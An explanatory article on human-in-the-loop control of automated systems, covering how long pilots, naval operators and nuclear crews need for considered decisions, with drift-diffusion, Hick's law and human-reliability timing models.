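# Human-in-the-loop control of autonomous systems: how much time and information an operator needs to decide

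## What has to happen before a person in the loop can decide?

In human-in-the-loop control, a machine does part of a job and a person approves or corrects its work or takes over the rest. A pilot supervises an autopilot, an operator watches a chemical plant that mostly runs itself, and the driver of a partly automated car sits ready to steer. The word "loop" comes from control engineering, where a controller senses the state of a system, acts on it and senses the result. Merat, Seppelt and colleagues (2018), in *The “Out-of-the-Loop” concept in automated driving*, trace one of the earliest uses of "out of the loop" to a 1972 patent for automated aircraft control, which described a computer directing planes without the human controller.

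Designers usually keep a person in the loop for cases that the machine handles badly or where somebody must answer for the outcome. The person can serve neither purpose if the situation changes before they understand it. The time needed to understand it depends on a series of steps, some much slower than others.

### One decision, step by step

One example is a near-collision between two light aircraft. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) advisory circular *Pilots' Role in Collision Avoidance* (2022) gives typical times for each part of a pilot's response. Suppose the pilot's aircraft carries a receiver that picks up the positions other aircraft broadcast and sounds an alert when one is on course to come too close.

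| Step | What happens | Seconds |
|---|---|---|
| The machine detects a problem | The receiver picks up the other aircraft and sounds an alert | about 1 (assumed) |
| The person notices | The pilot looks up from the instruments and refocuses | 1 to 2 |
| | The pilot sees an object and recognises an aircraft | 1.1 |
| The person understands | The pilot realises that the two aircraft are on a collision course | 5.0 |
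| The person chooses | The pilot decides to turn left or right | 4.0 |
| The person acts | The pilot's muscles respond | 0.4 |
| The action takes effect | The aircraft begins to move | 2.0 |

Without the alert and the refocusing, the steps add up to 12.5 seconds. Two light aircraft flying head-on at 120 knots each would close about a kilometre and a half in that time. Understanding and choosing take nine of those seconds, and moving the controls takes less than half a second. A reaction-time test in which someone presses a button when a light comes on therefore leaves out most of what the pilot has to do.

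Pilots are slow to recognize a collision course because the other aircraft hardly seems to move in the windscreen. It stays small for a relatively long time and then suddenly appears to grow, so the most dangerous object in view is also one of the hardest to notice. The pilot also has to find the aircraft first, and the table doesn't include the time this search takes. The FAA notes that the eyes take in nearly 200 degrees but can identify an object only within about 10 to 15 degrees.

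The circular takes these typical values from US naval aviation data by way of a Canadian accident report. They apply to a pilot who is already at the controls and has two options. An operator who must first work out which of several alarms matters, and then what could be done about it, will probably need longer.

### Time required, time available and the considered decision

The time required is the part of the sequence that the pilot takes to notice, understand, choose and act. In the example, it is about 12 seconds from the alert, plus the search. It varies between people and between occasions, so it is a distribution, and a single figure can mislead. For example, if the typical pilot needs exactly as long as the situation allows, about half of pilots will be late.

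The time available is how long a person has before the decision no longer matters. On 13 May 2019, two aircraft collided near Ketchikan, Alaska. US accident investigators concluded that a traffic alert would have given 30 to 39 seconds' warning, and at least 20 seconds in most other recent midair collisions. The aircraft's two-second lag also uses up part of that time. A Ketchikan pilot would have had at least 15 seconds to spare for finding the other aircraft, but a pilot with a 20-second warning would have only five or six.

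An operator can act in time without making a considered decision, which requires understanding the situation and weighing at least one alternative. A reflex or a routine click does not qualify, even when it turns out to be right. The speed of a response does not show whether the decision was considered.

*How Time Pressure Amplifies Framing Effects in Risky Decision-Making* (Gong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) is an eye-tracking study that analysed 26 students' choices between a certain sum and a gamble with the same expected value. A student who started with 60 yuan might see the certain option worded as keeping 15 yuan or as losing 45, which is the same outcome. With no time limit, the students took 2.0 to 2.5 seconds and chose the gamble 36% of the time when the certain option was worded as a gain and 49% when it was worded as a loss. With a one-second limit, they answered in about 0.7 seconds,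 and those figures became 11% and 85%. Their eyes settled on the options about five times per choice, down from about ten without the limit.

The students under the limit answered promptly, and a log of their key presses would have suggested efficient work, yet their answers followed the wording far more than the substance. The size of that effect is uncertain because the instructions changed along with the deadline. Every student worked under both conditions, but the researchers asked them to consider carefully in one and to hurry in the other. In a second experiment, where the two options appeared half a second apart, the deadline no longer strengthened the wording effect overall, and the result depended on which option came first. The halved inspection matters more for anyone who supervises operators, because it shows how much less people can look while still answering on time.

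### In, on and out of the loop

Writers on automation use "in the loop" in two senses, one of which concerns authority. Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012), a report calling for a ban on fully autonomous weapons, says a human is in the loop when a weapon can select targets and deliver force only on a human command. A human is on the loop when the weapon can do both by itself, but an operator oversees it and can override it. A human is out of the loop when the weapon can do both without human input.

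The other sense concerns what the person is doing. Merat and colleagues, a working group of researchers and carmakers from Europe, North America and Japan, consider a driver in the loop when they physically control the car and monitor the situation. A driver who monitors while the car steers is on the loop. A driver who has stopped monitoring is out of the loop, even with both hands on the wheel. The group treats these as points on a continuum.

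A person can keep full authority and still be out of the loop. In a later briefing paper, Human Rights Watch (2013) counts a weapon as fully autonomous if a human is technically on the loop but supervises so little as to be effectively out of it. A person whose attention has lapsed still has the right to intervene, but needs more time to do so because they must first work out what has been happening.

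Psychologists call that picture situation awareness, which means knowing what is present, what it means and what is likely to happen next. The engineer Mica Endsley gave this definition in 1995, and Merat and colleagues build on it. They argue that paying attention is not enough, because a driver can watch the road without understanding how the traffic will develop. In the cockpit example, a pilot who has already spotted the other aircraft and judged its course when the alert sounds has done about six seconds of work that a pilot who was reading a chart still has to do.

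### What automation leaves for the person

Many operators of automated systems now work by supervisory control. A computer runs the process from moment to moment, while the person sets the goals, reads the computer's reports and steps in when something looks wrong. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), a short paper on industrial plants and flight decks, makes the classic argument that this job is harder than running the process by hand, even though it sounds easier.

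Designers automate the tasks they can specify and leave the operator the rest, chiefly monitoring and handling rare abnormal events. The operator loses the daily practice that used to prepare people for those events, and manual skill fades. A formerly expert operator who takes over may make the plant oscillate around its target, and then has to work out whether a strange reading comes from the original fault or from clumsy control. Knowledge of the process fades too, because people recall best what they use often. Yet operators have to take over when something has gone wrong and the job requires more skill than usual. Bainbridge worried that the automated plants of the time depended on the skills of former manual operators, which the next generation would never acquire.

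Bainbridge observed that operators of manual plants might come into the control room a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. Someone called to an automated plant in an emergency doesn't have that time, and anyone who must act quickly can do so only on "minimum information". Constant watching doesn't solve the problem, because even a highly motivated person can keep effective visual attention for only about half an hour on a display where little happens. An operator also can't check in real time a computer that weighs more variables and works faster than a person can, and can at most judge whether the result looks acceptable.

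Bainbridge drew rules of thumb from this for failures of different speeds. Manual shutdown is workable if the process can safely run on for several minutes while the operator works out what is happening. If the process fails within a few seconds, the response must be automatic, and nobody should build the plant if no reliable automatic response exists and the consequences of failure are unacceptable. For failures between these speeds, operators can gain time with responses they have practised until they need no thought, which takes frequent sessions on a realistic simulator. The most successful automated systems may thus need the greatest investment in training, because their operators have to step in least often.

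*Ironies of Automation* bases its argument on earlier studies, not all of which count against automation. In one, pilots using an autopilot reported less planning in abnormal flying conditions but more planning when the aircraft itself had an emergency, presumably because the autopilot freed them to think. Merat and colleagues review other experiments of the period that support the paper's main claim. In these, pilots whom automation had removed from manual control were slower to detect a change in how the aircraft handled and recovered less well. For cars, the same group wrote in 2018 that this harm was commonly suggested but still lacked concrete evidence.

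### How time pressure changes judgement

A deadline does not always produce time pressure. The research protocol *Impact of a Search Engine on Clinical Decisions Under Time and System Effectiveness Constraints* uses "time pressure" only for a deadline that causes stress and makes people feel they have to cope with it. An operator who has rehearsed a procedure many times may feel little pressure even when the deadline is short.

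When people do feel time pressure, their attention narrows to the most conspicuous cues and they combine less information. Stress also impairs memory, reduces the number of alternatives people consider and makes them hold more firmly to their first choice. Neerincx, van der Mijn and Barnhoorn (2026) review these findings in *Aligning Human-Agent Teamwork Plans With Human Factors in Time-Critical Decision Making* and add that the stress can begin before any deadline arrives, when people expect to be rushed. People also choose on less evidence, which makes them faster but less accurate. Consistent with this, participants in the experiments that the clinical protocol summarises used fewer attributes of each option under significant pressure, leaned more on the negative ones and searched less deeply across the alternatives.

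How much worse the decisions become depends on the task. Open Forum's *How does stress affect decision making?* describes a test in which participants judged whether they could reach a target value without exceeding a weight limit. When the target was reachable, stress combined with time pressure cut decision quality from 83% to 57%, a little above guessing. The researchers had not planned that combination and are trying to replicate the result.

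Time pressure can make people more or less willing to take risks, so a designer cannot correct for it by assuming that rushed people err in one direction. Belli, Carrillat and colleagues (2024) pooled four decades of research in *How Does Time Pressure Influence Risk Preferences?* and found that time pressure made people more willing to take risks in 38.5% of the measured effects and less willing in 61.5%. Neerincx and colleagues point out that experts often develop rules of thumb that work well in uncertain conditions, so a hurried expert may act effectively without having weighed any alternative. That is a good reason to train people, but the expert's response is still not a considered decision.

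Groups under pressure similarly aim to finish quickly and agree, and they spend less effort comparing options. The Attentional Focus Model, a theory of how time limits affect groups, attributes this to the same narrowing of attention. This can work well for routine tasks, but in a complex situation it can lead everyone to settle on one answer too early. Having a second or third person in the control room therefore doesn't guarantee that anyone will raise an alternative.

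### A leader, some boats and a countdown

Machines can be members of such a group too. *Designing by Degree* (van Tuijn, van Dijk and colleagues, 2026) describes a naval surveillance team made up of one operator, several uncrewed boats and software that proposes what the boats should do. The operator is the team leader, the person who directs a team of people and machines and decides who does what. The software and each of the boats are automated nodes, meaning machines or software agents that hold a task or a decision within the team.

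When a boat's sensors pick up an unknown vessel, the software filters the data, suggests what the vessel might be and shows the reasons for the suggestion. The operator can open the unfiltered data to check. The software then ranks possible actions, and the operator picks one or creates another. Routine manoeuvres, such as keeping the boats out of each other's way, go ahead without approval. Safety-critical manoeuvres need the operator's approval, an arrangement known as command by permission.

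In one version of the design, the boats also carry out a safety-critical action if a visible countdown expires without a veto. Van Tuijn and colleagues still class this as human-approved execution. *Losing Humanity* defines in-the-loop control as requiring a human command, so by its definition the operator would be on the loop at that moment, since the boats act unless someone objects. The design is a concept that four experts have assessed, two in each of two rounds, and they preferred different degrees of automation for different steps of the decision.

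The countdown is a time budget, the time a system deliberately gives a person between its request and its own limit. Neerincx and colleagues hold that meaningful human control depends on both who makes the decision and how much time people have for informed judgement. An operator who lets the countdown run out may have agreed with the proposal or may still be trying to identify the vessel. With several boats at sea, a second request can arrive while the operator is still studying the first.

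## How does accuracy depend on the time allowed?

A designer who puts a countdown on an operator's screen needs to know how much each extra second improves the decision. Two well-known mathematical models from psychology are relevant. Hick's law relates the time people take to the number of possible responses. The drift-diffusion model relates that time to the quality of the evidence, and also gives the probability of a correct choice at any deadline.

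### Hick's law

In 1952 the psychologist W. E. Hick published a set of experiments with ten lamps arranged in an irregular circle. A lamp came on every five seconds, and the participant, at first only Hick, pressed the matching telegraph key. As the number of lamps in use rose from two to ten, reaction time grew with its logarithm:

T = a + b log₂ n

In this equation, n is the number of equally likely options, a is the part of the reaction time that doesn't depend on n, and b is the time added by each doubling of the options. Psychologists measure b in milliseconds per bit, where one bit is a choice between two equally likely options. Liu, Gori and colleagues (2020), in *How Relevant is Hick's Law for HCI?*, a review for designers of human-computer interfaces, put b at about 200 milliseconds per bit in the lamp experiment. At that rate, going from two keys to eight, which is two doublings,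 adds 0.4 seconds.

The slope depends heavily on how naturally the response fits the signal. In a pilot test with six young adults, *Age-related dedifferentiation of cognitive and motor slowing* found a slope of 31 milliseconds per bit when people reached for the button that lit up, and 68 when they reached for the one opposite. The slope falls almost to zero when people press whichever key vibrates under their finger. Practice also reduces it, in one case from 73 to 23 milliseconds per bit after two months. Liu and colleagues therefore apply the law only to simple tasks with two to 16 equally likely options (one to four bits).

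Having more options slows responses partly because each option comes up less often and less recently. In *The contribution of stimulus frequency and recency to set-size effects* (Van 't Wout, 2017), 24 people pressed keys in response to colours and shapes, with four options in one half of the session and six in the other. The two extra options slowed responses to ordinary signals by 150 milliseconds, but slowed responses to signals that appeared equally often and equally recently in both halves by only 52 milliseconds. An operator may therefore respond slowly to an alarm partly because it is rare.

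Participants in these experiments knew the right response to every signal in advance, so Hick's law describes something closer to a routine click than to a considered decision. Even for clicks, cutting a menu from eight items to four would save only a fifth of a second at Hick's rate.

Usher, Olami and McClelland's explanation of the logarithm leads to a more general model. They treat each option as a runner in a race, moving forward as noisy evidence for it comes in. With more runners, a wrong one is more likely to be ahead at any moment. Someone who wants to stay equally accurate must therefore wait for more evidence, and the amount required grows roughly with the logarithm of the number of options.

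### Evidence that builds up over time

The drift-diffusion model applies the same idea to two options. Suppose an operator has to decide whether an unknown vessel is a fishing boat or a threat. Each moment of looking yields a hint, and some hints mislead. Let x be the running total of the evidence, counted as positive when it favours the correct answer and starting at zero. Over a very short interval dt it changes by

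dx = μ dt + σ dW

The first term is the drift, the average gain towards the correct answer. The second term is noise, in which dW is a random step with a mean of zero and a variance of dt, and σ scales that step.

Adding up the steps until a deadline T gives an average total of μT. The random steps partly cancel, so their combined standard deviation is only σ√T. The useful evidence grows in proportion to time while the noise grows with its square root, which is why waiting helps. If both answers are equally likely beforehand, the operator does best to pick whichever one the total favours at the deadline. The chance of being right is

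P(correct) = Φ(μ√T / σ)

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. Bogacz, Brown and colleagues, in *The Physics of Optimal Decision Making*, show that no other use of the same evidence produces fewer errors at a fixed deadline.

The ratio μ/σ measures the quality of the evidence. The table uses illustrative values of 0.5 and 0.25 per root second.

| Deadline | Accuracy at quality 0.5 | Accuracy at quality 0.25 |
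|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 69% | 60% |
| 4 seconds | 84% | 69% |
| 10.8 seconds | 95% | 79% |
| 16 seconds | 98% | 84% |
| 43 seconds | over 99.9% | 95% |

The first second raises accuracy by 19 percentage points over a coin toss, while the 12 seconds between the second and fourth rows add only 14. Raising accuracy from 95% to 99% would double the time needed, from about 10.8 seconds to almost 22. Quality matters more than time, because the time needed for a given accuracy is inversely proportional to the square of the quality. Halving the quality quadruples the time needed for 95% accuracy, to about 43 seconds. These figures cover only the weighing of evidence, so the operator needs additional time to notice the request and move a hand.

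Accuracy has a limit even with unlimited time, contrary to what the simple model implies. Bogacz and colleagues describe an extended version in which the drift varies from one occasion to the next, because the signal or the person's attention varies. If the drift's standard deviation is half its average, reaching 95% accuracy in the example takes about 33 seconds. Accuracy can never exceed 98%, because on a few occasions the evidence points the wrong way and a longer look only makes the person surer of the wrong answer. In another variant, older evidence fades. A person who lost about 40% of it every second would level off at 84% accuracy, however long the countdown.

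### Deciding in one's own time

The formula assumes that the person answers exactly at the deadline. Psychologists call this interrogation. In the other standard arrangement, free response, people answer when they feel ready, and the model represents this with two boundaries at +z and −z. The decision ends when the evidence reaches either one. Boundaries far from zero make the person slow and accurate, and boundaries close to it make them quick and error-prone, which is how the model produces the speed-accuracy trade-off. Bogacz and colleagues give the error rate and the average decision time:

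error rate = 1 / (1 + e^(2μz/σ²))

average time = (z/μ) tanh(μz/σ²)

At a quality of 0.5, a person who sets the boundaries for 95% accuracy takes 5.3 seconds on average, about half the time a fixed deadline requires for the same accuracy. They finish early when the evidence happens to be clear and take longer when it isn't.

That average is a poor guide to how long a countdown should be. Decision times in the model have a long upper tail, with about 38% of these choices taking longer than 5.3 seconds and about 9% longer than 10.8 seconds. Suppose a designer times volunteers working at their own pace, finds an average of 5.3 seconds with one answer in 20 wrong, and sets the countdown to 5.3 seconds. At least one answer in eight will then be wrong.

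Most real countdowns lie between the two arrangements, since an operator may answer at any moment before the limit.

### What a prior expectation does

Operators seldom start from zero. If most alerts of a certain kind have been false, a sensible person leans towards "false alarm" before looking. Srivastava, Surana and colleagues (2013), in *Mixed Human-Robot Team Surveillance*, model an operator who checks drone footage for anomalies and represent the leaning as a starting point other than zero:

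x₀ = σ² ln(π / (1 − π)) / 2μ

Here π is the probability, before the person looks at any evidence, of the answer they lean towards. If 80% of alerts are false and the evidence is of the same quality as before, the starting point is equivalent to about 2.8 seconds of average evidence for "false alarm".

| Deadline | Correct on false alerts | Correct on real alerts | Correct overall |
|---|---|---|---|
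| 1 second | 97% | 19% | 81% |
| 4 seconds | 95% | 62% | 89% |
| 16 seconds | 99% | 95% | 98% |

With one second to decide, expecting most alerts to be false raises an operator's overall accuracy from 69% to 81%, but it also makes the operator miss more of the real ones. With less than 2.8 seconds, the operator identifies fewer than half of the real alerts. An operator who dismissed every alert unread would still be right 80% of the time. An organisation that judges its operators by overall accuracy could therefore sharply shorten the countdown and see little change in the score, while its operators missed most of the real alerts they are employed to catch.

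A person's prior expectation influences a decision most when time is shortest, because they have seen little evidence that could correct it. This may be partly why the wording of a gamble swayed the hurried students more.

### Why many models use an S-shaped curve

Without a prior expectation, accuracy rises fastest at the start and more and more slowly after that. Many models of operators instead use an S-shaped curve, or sigmoid, which is nearly flat at first, then steep, then flat again. Srivastava and colleagues describe their performance curve as a sigmoid. Hubbard, Kott and Martin (2016), in *Inducing and Mitigating a Self-Reinforcing Degradation in Decision-making Teams*, write that behavioural research overwhelmingly shows an S-shaped trade-off between speed and accuracy.

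A prior expectation alone can produce an accuracy curve that starts flat, climbs steeply and levels off. In the example, accuracy on the real alerts stays near zero for the first fraction of a second before it climbs. A delay before any evidence arrives has a similar effect. In the near-collision example, a pilot who is still looking up from the instruments has learned nothing about the other aircraft, so accuracy stays at the level of a guess until the pilot has looked up. The delay varies, so the average curve bends smoothly.

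The choice of axis can also produce a falling S-shaped curve. Hubbard and colleagues plot accuracy against workload, the number of decisions a person must make in a given time, so a higher workload leaves less time for each decision. Plotted this way, even the unbiased drift-diffusion model gives a falling S. At a quality of 0.5, its accuracy is 99.7% at two decisions a minute, 96% at five, 89% at ten and 81% at twenty, with the steepest decline at around five. At very high workloads, its accuracy falls towards 50%, the accuracy of a guess between two options, while accuracy in Hubbard and colleagues' model falls to zero. That would make sense if late decisions count as wrong.

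The shape of the curve affects how a designer should handle a crowded queue. If accuracy rises fastest in the first moments of looking, a glance at every item is worthwhile. If the curve starts flat, a glance adds almost no accuracy, and it may be better to drop some items and look properly at the rest. Srivastava and colleagues' software uses such a curve to recommend how long to spend on each task.

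### What the experiments support

Much of the evidence comes from tasks such as judging which way a cloud of dots is moving when only some of the dots move together. Experimenters can make the direction harder to see by reducing that share, and can let people answer when they are ready or make them answer at a signal. Bogacz and colleagues report that the model accounts for both the accuracy of people's answers and the lopsided spread of their reaction times. Recordings from monkeys doing the task also support the model. Certain neurons that help control eye movements fire faster as the trial goes on, and the moment at which their firing reaches a fixed rate predicts when the animal responds.

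*Evidence accumulation modelling in the wild* (Boag, Strickland and colleagues, 2022) reviews experiments in simulated air-traffic control, driving and ship surveillance that used the drift-diffusion model and similar models. In the surveillance task, participants watched a drone's view of five shipping lanes, partly hidden by cloud, and classified ships by the equipment on deck. When the deadline was tighter, they put in more effort and took in evidence faster overall, but this made up for only part of the lost time. The gap between the evidence for right and wrong answers shrank, and accuracy fell.

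This result complicates the worked example, which assumes that a deadline reduces how long the operator looks but not how well. If time pressure also lowers the quality of looking by a fifth, accuracy with a four-second deadline is 79% instead of 84%. Time pressure can also change the effect of distractions. *The time-course of distractor-based activation modulates effects of speed-accuracy tradeoffs* reports that putting speed ahead of accuracy increased the delay from distracting information in one standard laboratory task and reduced it in another. A curve measured without time pressure will therefore not reliably predict performance under it.

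The time available affects how long people take to decide, as well as whether they finish deciding. *Should I Stay or Should I Go?* found that when turning left across oncoming traffic, most participants took longer to decide to go if the oncoming car was further off in time. The simple model, with fixed boundaries, predicts the opposite, because the evidence for going is stronger when the car is further off. The model could reproduce the result once its boundaries moved closer together as the car approached, so that drivers settled for less evidence as their time ran out.

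*Knowing When to Move* (Bontje, van Waveren and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 28 publications that apply such models to traffic behaviour such as braking, crossing and overtaking. In several comparisons, models that accumulate evidence outperformed those with a fixed reaction delay, but they did not consistently outperform other kinds of model, and findings are mixed on whether shrinking boundaries improve the fit. Most publications that estimated the model's parameters pooled their participants, and most did not test the result on new data. Pooling is a serious weakness when setting a time budget, because the budget depends on how long slower people take. Estimating parameters for each person is laborious and can require far more decisions than an operator makes in real emergencies. In *Quantifying the effects of prospective memory and ongoing task difficulty*, each of the 48 participants made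 1,600 judgements about whether two aircraft would pass too close.

### From simple choices to complex and team decisions

Typical laboratory choices take less than 1.5 seconds. An operator who has to diagnose a fault may need minutes, and there is much less reason to trust the speed-accuracy curves at that timescale. Hubbard and colleagues acknowledge that conclusive evidence of a speed-accuracy trade-off in complex tasks, such as team decisions, is scarce, which they attribute to the experiments being difficult even for basic tasks. They conjecture that the S-shaped curve also applies to complex tasks. They argue that every mental process takes time, so quality must suffer when a decision is due before those processes can finish. That is a good reason to expect some loss of accuracy, but it doesn't establish the shape of the curve or the number of seconds at which the loss begins.

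In every study Boag and colleagues review, the standard models closely fitted decisions averaging roughly two to ten seconds, and their parameters responded to workload and difficulty much as they do in short tasks. These models assume one continuous build-up of evidence, and the usual objection is that a long decision probably consists of several stages. However, the models also closely fitted simulated decisions of up to 7.4 seconds that were designed to break the single-stage assumption.

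The simulations suggest that the models remain useful for measurement when the single-stage assumption fails, but they also mean that a close fit cannot establish that a real decision had only one stage. However, in one study with several items on screen, the models fit very poorly when the researchers made the wrong assumption about whether people handled the items together or one after another. Boag and colleagues recommend looking for converging evidence when response times are long, and note that models with several stages exist but can be demanding to fit.

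Ten seconds would be just enough for the pilot, who spends nine understanding and choosing, but not for a naval operator who opens the unfiltered sensor data, rejects the software's ranked options and devises another. The two-option model assumes the options are already known, whereas an operator making a considered decision may also have to find them. For such decisions, the model is better used to compare designs, such as a clearer display and a longer countdown, than to set the countdown in seconds.

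A team may need more or less time than a single operator, depending on how its members work. If three people collected independent evidence of equal quality and pooled it perfectly, the time needed for 95% accuracy would fall from 10.8 seconds to 3.6 under the model. If all three read the same faulty sensor, they would share its errors, and the gain could disappear. Talking also takes time, which the equation doesn't include.

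## How is the time for a whole task estimated?

When a nuclear plant loses cooling water, the crew has to read the alarms, find the fault, agree on a procedure and carry it out. That can take minutes or hours and involves many separate choices, so the drift-diffusion model can't estimate the total time. Engineers can add up the time for each step in a simulation or time crews as they perform the whole task. They can also try to predict a particular operator's speed from live signals such as gaze and heart rate.

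### Simulating the task step by step

Task-network simulation starts with a list of the steps in a task and the order in which people do them. The analyst gives each step a range of likely durations, using measurements, published data or experts' estimates, and sets the chance that the step fails or leads to a different next step. A computer then draws a random duration for each step, follows the path to the end and records the total time. The totals from thousands of runs form a distribution of the time the task takes.

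Suppose an operator takes an average of one minute to read an alarm, five minutes to find the cause and four to carry out the remedy, with standard deviations of 0.3, 2 and 1 minutes. If the durations are independent and normally distributed, the total averages ten minutes, and about 1.3% of runs take longer than 15. Now suppose that in one run in five the operator first settles on the wrong cause and has to repeat the search. The average rises by only a minute, but 11% of runs now take longer than 15 minutes.

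The result also depends on whether an operator who is slow at one step is slow at the others. When the computer draws each duration separately, a quick step often makes up for a slow one. If a tired operator is equally slow at all three steps, 6.5% of runs exceed 15 minutes instead of 1.3%, even when nobody picks the wrong cause.

Adding up the times of individual steps can work very well for routine tasks. In *Project Ernestine*, Gray, John and Atwood (1993) compared two workstations for telephone operators who helped callers place calls. They used the GOMS method, which breaks a task into goals and the elementary actions that achieve them. The analysis predicted that the proposed workstation would be slower than the existing one, contrary to expectations, and data from operators at work confirmed this. The extra time would have cost the telephone company almost $2 million a year.

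The same approach can show whether a crew is large enough before anyone builds the control room. Laughery, Plott and colleagues (1996), in *Discrete Event Simulation as a Tool*, applied it to the size of nuclear operating crews. They recommended combining simulation with experience, expert judgement and experiments, because a prediction is more credible when all four support it.

Reliable durations for the steps are harder to obtain than the software. *Time Distribution Analysis for Task Primitives to Support Dynamic Human Reliability Analysis* compared the times that student and professional operators took to perform elementary control-room actions with 13 statistical distributions, and identified suitable distributions for nine types of action. Even with good durations, a simulation includes only the mistakes that the analyst anticipated. This limitation matters more for a crew in an emergency,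 who may do something that isn't in the network, than for a telephone operator who handles similar calls all day.

### Timing crews in a nuclear simulator

Nuclear engineers estimate how often people will fail at a task as part of assessing the risk of an accident, a practice called human reliability analysis. In 1984, researchers working for the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), a US research body for the power industry, proposed a formula for failures caused by slowness. It is called the Human Cognitive Reliability (HCR) correlation:

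P(no response by time t) = exp(−[(t/T½ − C) / A]^B)

T½ is the median crew response time. A, B and C set the shape of the curve, and their values depend on whether the crew is performing a practised skill, following a rule or reasoning about an unfamiliar problem. The analyst adjusts the median for the operators' experience, their stress and the quality of the controls.

In one published example, a crew must shut down a reactor by hand after the automatic shutdown fails. The crew's median response time is normally 25 seconds, and the analyst adds 28% for stress, which raises it to 32 seconds. The crew has 79 seconds before pressure in the reactor rises too far. With the values for a practised skill (A = 0.407, B = 1.2 and C = 0.7), the formula gives a 0.3% chance of no response in time. Without the stress adjustment it gives 0.02%, so a seven-second increase in the median makes failure about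 17 times as likely.

In the Operator Reliability Experiments, EPRI tested these assumptions by timing crews in training simulators. *Advances in human reliability analysis methodology* (Moieni, Spurgin and Singh, 1994) describes software that grew out of this work. The software records when the instructor introduces a fault, when each alarm sounds and when the operators act. To produce a time-reliability curve, the analyst sorts the crews' times from fastest to slowest and plots the share of crews that haven't yet responded at each moment.

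*Interim results and conclusions of the EPRI operator reliability experiments program* (Worledge, Joksimovich and Spurgin, 1988) reported that the basic hypotheses behind the HCR curve were partially valid. The completed experiments, however, did not support the separate curves for skills, rules and unfamiliar problems, or the adjustments for experience, stress and the quality of the controls. In a 2006 review of such methods, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) concluded that using the original HCR model was "not defensible".

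The experiments did not support the fixed adjustments for stress and experience, though either may still affect operators. The researchers found that conditions at a particular plant could change the median time. The timing of the alarms and readings relative to the moment when the crew had to respond helped explain the differences between crews. Japanese simulator experiments described in *Model, Method, and Data Issues in Human Reliability Analysis (HRA)* (2024) similarly found that time-reliability curves depend on the accident scenario and the type of crew.

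In an earlier NRC simulator study, operators' response times were not systematically related to the severity of the event, although a draft design standard of the time used severity to set how long operators were allowed. The operators generally responded within the standard's limits. Those with more experience of running power plants were only slightly faster.

### The chance of running out of time

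EPRI replaced the HCR curve with a simpler one, which needs only a median and a measure of spread:

P(no response in time) = 1 − Φ(ln(T/T½) / s)

T is the time left for diagnosis after subtracting the time needed to carry out the response, and Φ is the same bell-curve function as in the accuracy formula. The formula treats response times as lognormal, meaning their logarithms follow a bell curve. This distribution has no values below zero and allows for a few crews that take much longer than the rest. The log standard deviation, s, measures how widely the crews' response times vary.

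The same formula can describe a whole task if T½ and T cover everything from the first alarm to the last action. For example, if a task has a median time of 10 minutes and a log standard deviation of 0.5, about two-thirds of crews finish in 6 to 16.5 minutes. If 20 minutes are available, about 8% of crews run out of time, because the natural logarithm of 20/10 is 0.69, dividing by 0.5 gives 1.39, and that share of a standard bell curve lies above 1.39. If 30 minutes are available, 1.4% run out of time.

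The estimate is very sensitive to the spread in crews' times. Chang (2024), in *IDHEAS Suite for Human Reliability Analysis*, an overview of the NRC's current methods, reports that lognormal distributions generally fit these times better than the alternatives. Chang measures the spread as the ratio of the time within which 95% of crews finish to the median time. In EPRI's data, this ratio could be as high as six, with the larger values occurring in control-room tasks shorter than about 20 minutes. A ratio of two seemed a reasonable limit for long tasks. Ratios of six and two correspond to log standard deviations of about 1.09 and 0.42.

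| Time available | Late, if s = 0.42 | Late, if s = 0.5 | Late, if s = 1.09 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 17% | 21% | 36% |
| 20 minutes | 5% | 8% | 26% |
| 30 minutes | 0.5% | 1.4% | 16% |
| 60 minutes | under 0.01% | 0.02% | 5% |

The median task time is 10 minutes in all three columns. A designer who knows only the median can't tell whether half an hour is ample or too short for one crew in six. Jefferson, Coles and colleagues (2024), in *Estimating the Contributions to Human Error Probability*, note that analysts typically reduce the time required to a single figure, such as the mean or the maximum. Analysts get this figure from walkthroughs, training records or interviews with experienced operators.

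The time available can vary too. If its median is 30 minutes and its log standard deviation is 0.3, the share of crews that run out of time rises from 1.4% to 3%. Chang reports that analysts have little information about this variation. Operators can also change the time available while they work, for example by adjusting the flow of water to a steam generator. Chang recommends using a fixed value for the time available in conventional risk assessments until better guidance exists.

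In its current method, IDHEAS-ECA, the NRC calculates the chance that the time required exceeds the time available and calls it Pₜ. It separately estimates P꜀, the chance that people fail even with adequate time because they miss a cue, misunderstand the situation, choose badly, carry out the action wrongly or coordinate poorly with another team. Analysts adjust this second estimate for conditions such as training, fatigue and time pressure. The overall probability of failure is

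P = 1 − (1 − P꜀)(1 − Pₜ)

If the crew in the example has a 1% chance of a mistake of this kind, its overall chance of failure is about 9% with 20 minutes available and 2.4% with 30. The formula never gives less than 1%, however long the crew has. EPRI's curve has no such minimum, because under its assumptions every crew eventually reaches the right diagnosis.

Simulator exercises show why the floor matters. In one that Chang describes, 14 crews had to notice that a cooling pump had stopped. One crew missed the alarm, even though the alarm panel had been dark just beforehand and the new alarm should have stood out. Moieni and colleagues report that at least 14 crews could not restore the main water supply to the steam generators because of a mistake in one plant's written procedure, which extra time would not have corrected.

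The two kinds of failure are harder to separate in practice. The NRC defines the time required as the time a crew takes when it makes no mistakes in understanding the situation or choosing what to do, but Chang notes that the available data include crews that did, for example by starting the wrong procedure and returning to the right one later. An analyst who uses those times may count the same mistake twice, once as added time and once as an error. As of October 2024, the NRC was still writing its guidance on the spread of times and had little data on work outside control rooms.

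Small samples are a further problem. If all 14 crews in an exercise finish in time, the true failure rate could still be as high as 19%, at the usual 95% confidence level. A figure such as 0.02% therefore comes from extending the fitted curve far beyond anything the researchers observed. EPRI itself warned that this could be "extremely optimistic" for tasks with long time limits, and for those it recommended a method based on the possible causes of failure instead.

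The approach can also be used for short tasks and for tasks outside reactors. Another NRC document applies it to people who have 60 seconds to escape from a confined space.

### Predicting from gaze and heart rate

Simulation and timing people in a simulator both give a distribution of task times for operators in general. Before a system requests a decision, it would also help to know whether the current operator is likely to be slow that day. Eye trackers can record gaze and pupil size, and chest straps or watches can record the heartbeat. Mental effort tends to widen the pupils and make the intervals between heartbeats more regular.

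To estimate a time from such signals, researchers record them just before a request and measure how long the person takes to respond. They fit a statistical model to many such pairs and test it on other people. In operation, the system feeds the operator's current readings into the model, which returns a probability distribution for the time that operator needs at that moment.

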